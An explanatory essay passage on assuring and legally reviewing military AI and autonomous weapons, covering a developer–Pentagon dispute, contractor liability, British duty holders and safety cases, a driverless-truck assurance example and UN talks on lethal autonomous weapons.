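Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things. Testers can investigate Anthropic's technical claim about reliability, but no test can settle the Pentagon's main point, which was about who has the authority to decide. Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how their forces fight, and a commander can't rely on a supplier that might object halfway through a war. But having the authority to use a model doesn't make it reliable, so if its maker says it isn't good enough for a task, the Pentagon should want to see the failures behind that judgement before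 assigning the task to that model or a competitor's.

A contract can separate these questions. The developer could list the uses it has tested, disclose known failures and agree to answer questions about a new use within a few days. The government would decide whether to go ahead, and would have to record any decision to go beyond the developer's evidence. This would deal with most objections about reliability, but it would not satisfy a company that objects to a use on moral grounds, which should remain free not to sell.

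Liability gives developers a weaker incentive than one might expect. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not.

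The third condition rewards a developer for disclosing known faults, but not for looking for new ones. The first condition may be hard to satisfy when a system's behaviour comes from training, because no specification describes precisely what a neural network will do. The protection is even broader in combat. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the makers of the Aegis air-defence system after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

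A bystander injured by the interceptor's wreckage at the city base would have a better chance in court, because nobody is fighting a war there. The developer's defence might depend on whether it had told the Army that it had tested the interceptor only over empty desert. A careful developer would therefore put that in writing before the first sale, which would give the official who receives the city's request a reason to treat the move to the city as a material change.

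## British risk owners and the legal review of new methods of warfare

In the British armed forces, a named senior person called a *duty holder* answers for the risk that a dangerous activity will accidentally kill someone. American rules divide the work of noticing a change, producing evidence and accepting the risk among several offices, and name nobody to accept the risk of a new tactic alone. A British duty holder can have others watch for changes and gather evidence, but remains personally accountable for deciding that the risk is acceptable.

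### Duty holders and safety cases

The system is most developed in military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, criticised the Ministry of Defence in 2009 for an organisation so complicated that responsibility for the aircraft's safety was hard to trace. The ministry then created the Military Aviation Authority, whose Regulatory Article 1020 covers three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder is often the commander of an air station, the operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of a service.

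Each duty holder must keep the risk to life tolerable and *as low as reasonably practicable*, meaning that reducing it further would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot show this must restrict or stop the flying, or refer the risk upwards.

The duty holder shows this with a *safety case*. Defence Standard 00-056, the ministry's standard for safety management, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a drone over the sea therefore does not cover the same drone over a town.

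The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies the same thinking to AI. Risk owners, the people answerable for particular risks, must judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence for it is adequate. If they are very uncertain, as they may be in a fast-moving operation, they must understand the uncertainty and explain the risks to everyone involved. The duty holder and the operator share responsibility for how the AI behaves with others, such as whoever must answer for the training data.

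Each major part of the ministry now also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from its developers to the forces, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This makes it harder for either side to assume the other has dealt with a problem. An organisation can approve minor and moderate ethical risks itself, but severe and critical ones go to one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to a minister.

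In a cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The directive is therefore better evidence of what the ministry wants than of what its project teams do.

### Leaving the stated use

JSP 936 uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions a system is designed to work in, a concept similar to an operating envelope. Testers must show that the AI works across this domain, including at its edges, and that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside it. The second requirement is especially useful for adapted uses.

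The ministry requires people to re-examine how they control a system and who is responsible for it if the context of use changes. A material change in the project's scope or outputs can also require a new ethical risk assessment. Before reusing an existing model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and intended conditions to understand the risk. The American counter-drone memorandum pushes officials to accept evidence that others have already accepted, whereas the British directive requires the new risk owner to be personally satisfied. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

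All this depends on noticing the change. The ministry requires monitoring of the operational environment at a "contextually appropriate rate" but doesn't specify one. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as its data, enemies or tasks change. Checking every six months would be far too infrequent for a drone in Ukraine, but possibly reasonable for stock-control software.

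A commander at war may not have time to extend a safety case. The British rules for releasing aircraft to service therefore allow special clearances, including one for use on limited evidence and one for operational emergencies. These let a unit exceed the normal limits, but someone with authority has to make that decision knowingly and record it. The American unit that wanted to launch six drones down a busy road could have used a procedure like this, but only if it realised that it was exceeding the limits.

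### A case for a driverless truck

A safety case is one kind of assurance case. Britain's offshore oil industry formally adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022). An assurance case has four main parts. The *claim* is what engineers want to show, the *evidence* is what they have found out, the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the *context* states the use and conditions for which the claim is meant to hold. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence, and they write down their assumptions.

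Suppose an army wants a driverless truck to carry rations along a gravel road between two camps, by day and in dry weather, at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Military police keep civilians off the road. The main claim is that the truck is acceptably safe for this job. The argument is that it could hurt someone by hitting them, leaving the road or stopping in a bad place, and that five smaller claims together show each of these is unlikely. The table shows how changing the road, the weather or the mission would affect those claims.

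| Claim | Evidence | Road through a village | Heavy rain | Carrying wounded soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a person 40 metres ahead | 500 staged crossings | Fails: parked cars hide people | Fails: water on the lenses | Holds |
| Stops within 15 metres | Brake tests on dry gravel | Holds if the surface is as good | Fails: less grip | Doubtful: hard braking may injure patients |
| Stays on the road | 300 trips on this route | Fails: new route | Doubtful: puddles hide the edge | Holds |
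| Few people are exposed | Police records of the closed road | Fails | Holds | Fails: people are aboard |
| Stopping is a safe response to any fault | Breakdown and recovery drills | Doubtful: may block the street | Holds | Fails: delay may kill a patient |

Heavy rain shows why reviewers should not check the claims one at a time. At 30 kilometres an hour the truck covers 8.3 metres a second. If the software takes half a second to react and the truck slows by 5 metres per second every second on dry gravel, it needs

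8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² / (2 × 5) ≈ 11 metres

to stop. On wet mud it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, and the distance rises to about 21.5 metres. Suppose that rain also cuts the detection distance from 40 metres to 20. With good brakes, 20 metres of warning would be enough. With poor brakes, 40 metres would be enough. With both problems at once, the truck hits the person.

By the same calculation, the truck would stop in about 10.5 metres at 20 kilometres an hour even on the mud, so the duty holder could approve trips in the rain at that speed once tests had confirmed the figures. Approval for the village would require far more new evidence, although the brake tests would still be useful.

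The last claim in the table is the easiest to overlook. Engineers may never write down that a truck can safely stop because it seems obvious to them, and then nobody will notice when a new mission makes the claim false. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence AI, divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. Maintaining assurance could mean automatically logging the truck's route, load and weather conditions on each trip, and alerting the duty holder if any of them does not match the context in the case.

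### Looking for evidence of safety

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this confirmation bias as an objection to safety cases in 2011, and argued that engineers should try to show how a system could be dangerous.

The Nimrod had a safety case too. Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and concluded that a competent case would have prevented the accident. Part of that record also came from a different use of the aircraft, before engineers hurriedly added in-flight refuelling in 1982 for the Falklands War.

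Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and concentrating them on the risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases". Critics can also find the weak point in a written argument much more easily than in a pile of test reports with no stated conclusion. For example, someone who doubts that few people are exposed to the truck can ask how often the police left the gate unguarded.

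This reply is convincing only if someone competent challenges the case. JSP 936 requires separate data for verifying a model, and a separate team uses that data to check the model's performance. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on discussions with people in the field, identifies two further difficulties. Objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict are hard to find, and auditors need to know a lot about both safety and data science.

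An organisation could measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some, as software engineers sometimes do. Suppose a colleague hides 10 errors in the truck's case, and the reviewers find 6 of them along with 12 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers caught 60% of the genuine errors, so the case had about 12 / 0.6 = 20, and about 8 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because planted errors are unlikely to include a false belief that everyone shares, such as that an old aircraft must be safe.

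### When a tactic is a new method of warfare

A weapon can have a good safety case and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Weapons and means are roughly the equipment, and a method is the way forces use it. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, they need test results to answer these questions, because a specification doesn't show how often a drone mistakes a lorry for a radar vehicle.

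In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held that lawyers cannot assess a weapon apart from the way forces will use it, so they should consider doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement. It also called for reviews of existing weapons after modification.

A new tactic should get its own legal review if it changes a fact on which the earlier legal conclusion depended. This is more practical than reading "method" literally, which might include every new way of setting an ambush, more than any state has enough lawyers to review. If lawyers approved the radar-hunting drone partly because it would fly alone over empty desert, launching six along a busy road deserves a new review. Moving a launch from noon to dawn would need one only if the drone's camera confuses vehicles in poor light. To apply this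 test, lawyers would have to list the facts they relied on, much as engineers state the context of an assurance case. Even without a new review, commanders must take precautions to protect civilians in each attack.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Wood and Hamilton explain that it has reviewed the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and that Directive 5000.01 now requires these reviews. The legal reviews are separate from the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The requirement applies to acquiring weapons, so a new tactic for an old weapon does not trigger it. Legal advisers may still examine the tactic when they review an operational plan, but they are less likely to have test data.

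Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a state has effective reviews. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Ukraine said that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews while some parties have none, according to an unofficial transcript (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

### When an update makes a new weapon

The same talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have considered which modifications to a weapon need a legal review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, covered changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain preferred "material" to "significant" because it is the more familiar standard in legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns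 for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant" because states might interpret it too permissively.

Ukraine defended the separate provision on reviewing modifications as a safeguard against misuse, even though its units sometimes change their drones' software within days. Turkey, which like the United States is not a party to the Protocol, said for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations (UN transcript, 4 September 2026).

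Under any of these wordings, an update that lets a drone attack lorries as well as radars should count, and one that only saves battery power should not. Gradual changes are harder to classify. Suppose that a drone wrongly identifies 1% of the objects it examines, and that each weekly update makes this 5% worse, which nobody considers significant. After 30 updates the error rate is

1% × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3%.

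Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one the lawyers approved, not with the previous week's.

JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, since a model can lose an old skill while learning a new one. A weapon that keeps learning in service may have no identifiable point at which an update occurs. Figueiredo and colleagues noted that such a system may even change during testing, so that repeating a test gives a different result. The expert group's draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.

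### Reviewing while engineers build

Wood and Hamilton proposed in September 2026 that NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The advisers would comment on designs when the company wanted them to, and the review would run alongside development instead of starting at the end. An adviser might catch a defect when it enters version 3 of the software. If reviewers first see version 10, engineers may have to rework everything they have built on the defect since. The proposal could help legal reviews, senior policy reviews and testing, because all three draw on much of the same evidence.

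Placing legal advisers with manufacturers would probably save time, but a company in a hurry could keep its adviser away from an awkward design. An adviser who helped to shape a weapon may find it hard to criticise later, so someone else should make the final decision. Advisers at the factory would also hear about a unit's new tactics later than they hear about software changes, so a review that is meant to be continuous needs someone with the units too.

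### What the UN text says about testing

The expert group's December 2025 draft said that states should test autonomous weapons, including with realistic simulations of how forces would use them. By July 2026 the draft was more demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for weapons whose targeting functions were adequately predictable and reliable.

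States disputed this wording in the final week. Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain argued that simulations may be unnecessary if other evidence establishes how a weapon will perform. The British argument is fair for a simple weapon that has had many live trials, but simulation may be the only way to test a weapon in rare or dangerous conditions.

The ICRC also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may have dropped them off by the time a weapon reaches it, and no operator would be there to notice. The rule would directly restrict adapted use, because forces could not switch a radar-hunting drone to civilian lorries that might be carrying ammunition.

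The group adopted its report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. States removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development from the final version, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed measures still rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances can be understood (the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A tester could argue that understanding a weapon's effects requires measuring how predictable they are, but could no longer cite a reference to predictability in the text.

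The group's definition may help with adapted uses. Shortly before the adoption, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not accepted proposals to base it on what the system was designed for. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself would therefore fall within the definition even if a state called it a reconnaissance aircraft.

In November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Any one country can block the result because the members decide by consensus (AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

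The December draft called for reviews of modified weapons, but not of unmodified weapons that forces use in a new way. It did prohibit using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". A commander with a new tactic would therefore have to recognise, without a formal review, that the circumstances had changed. Negotiators could partly close this gap by extending the provision on modifications to material changes of use.
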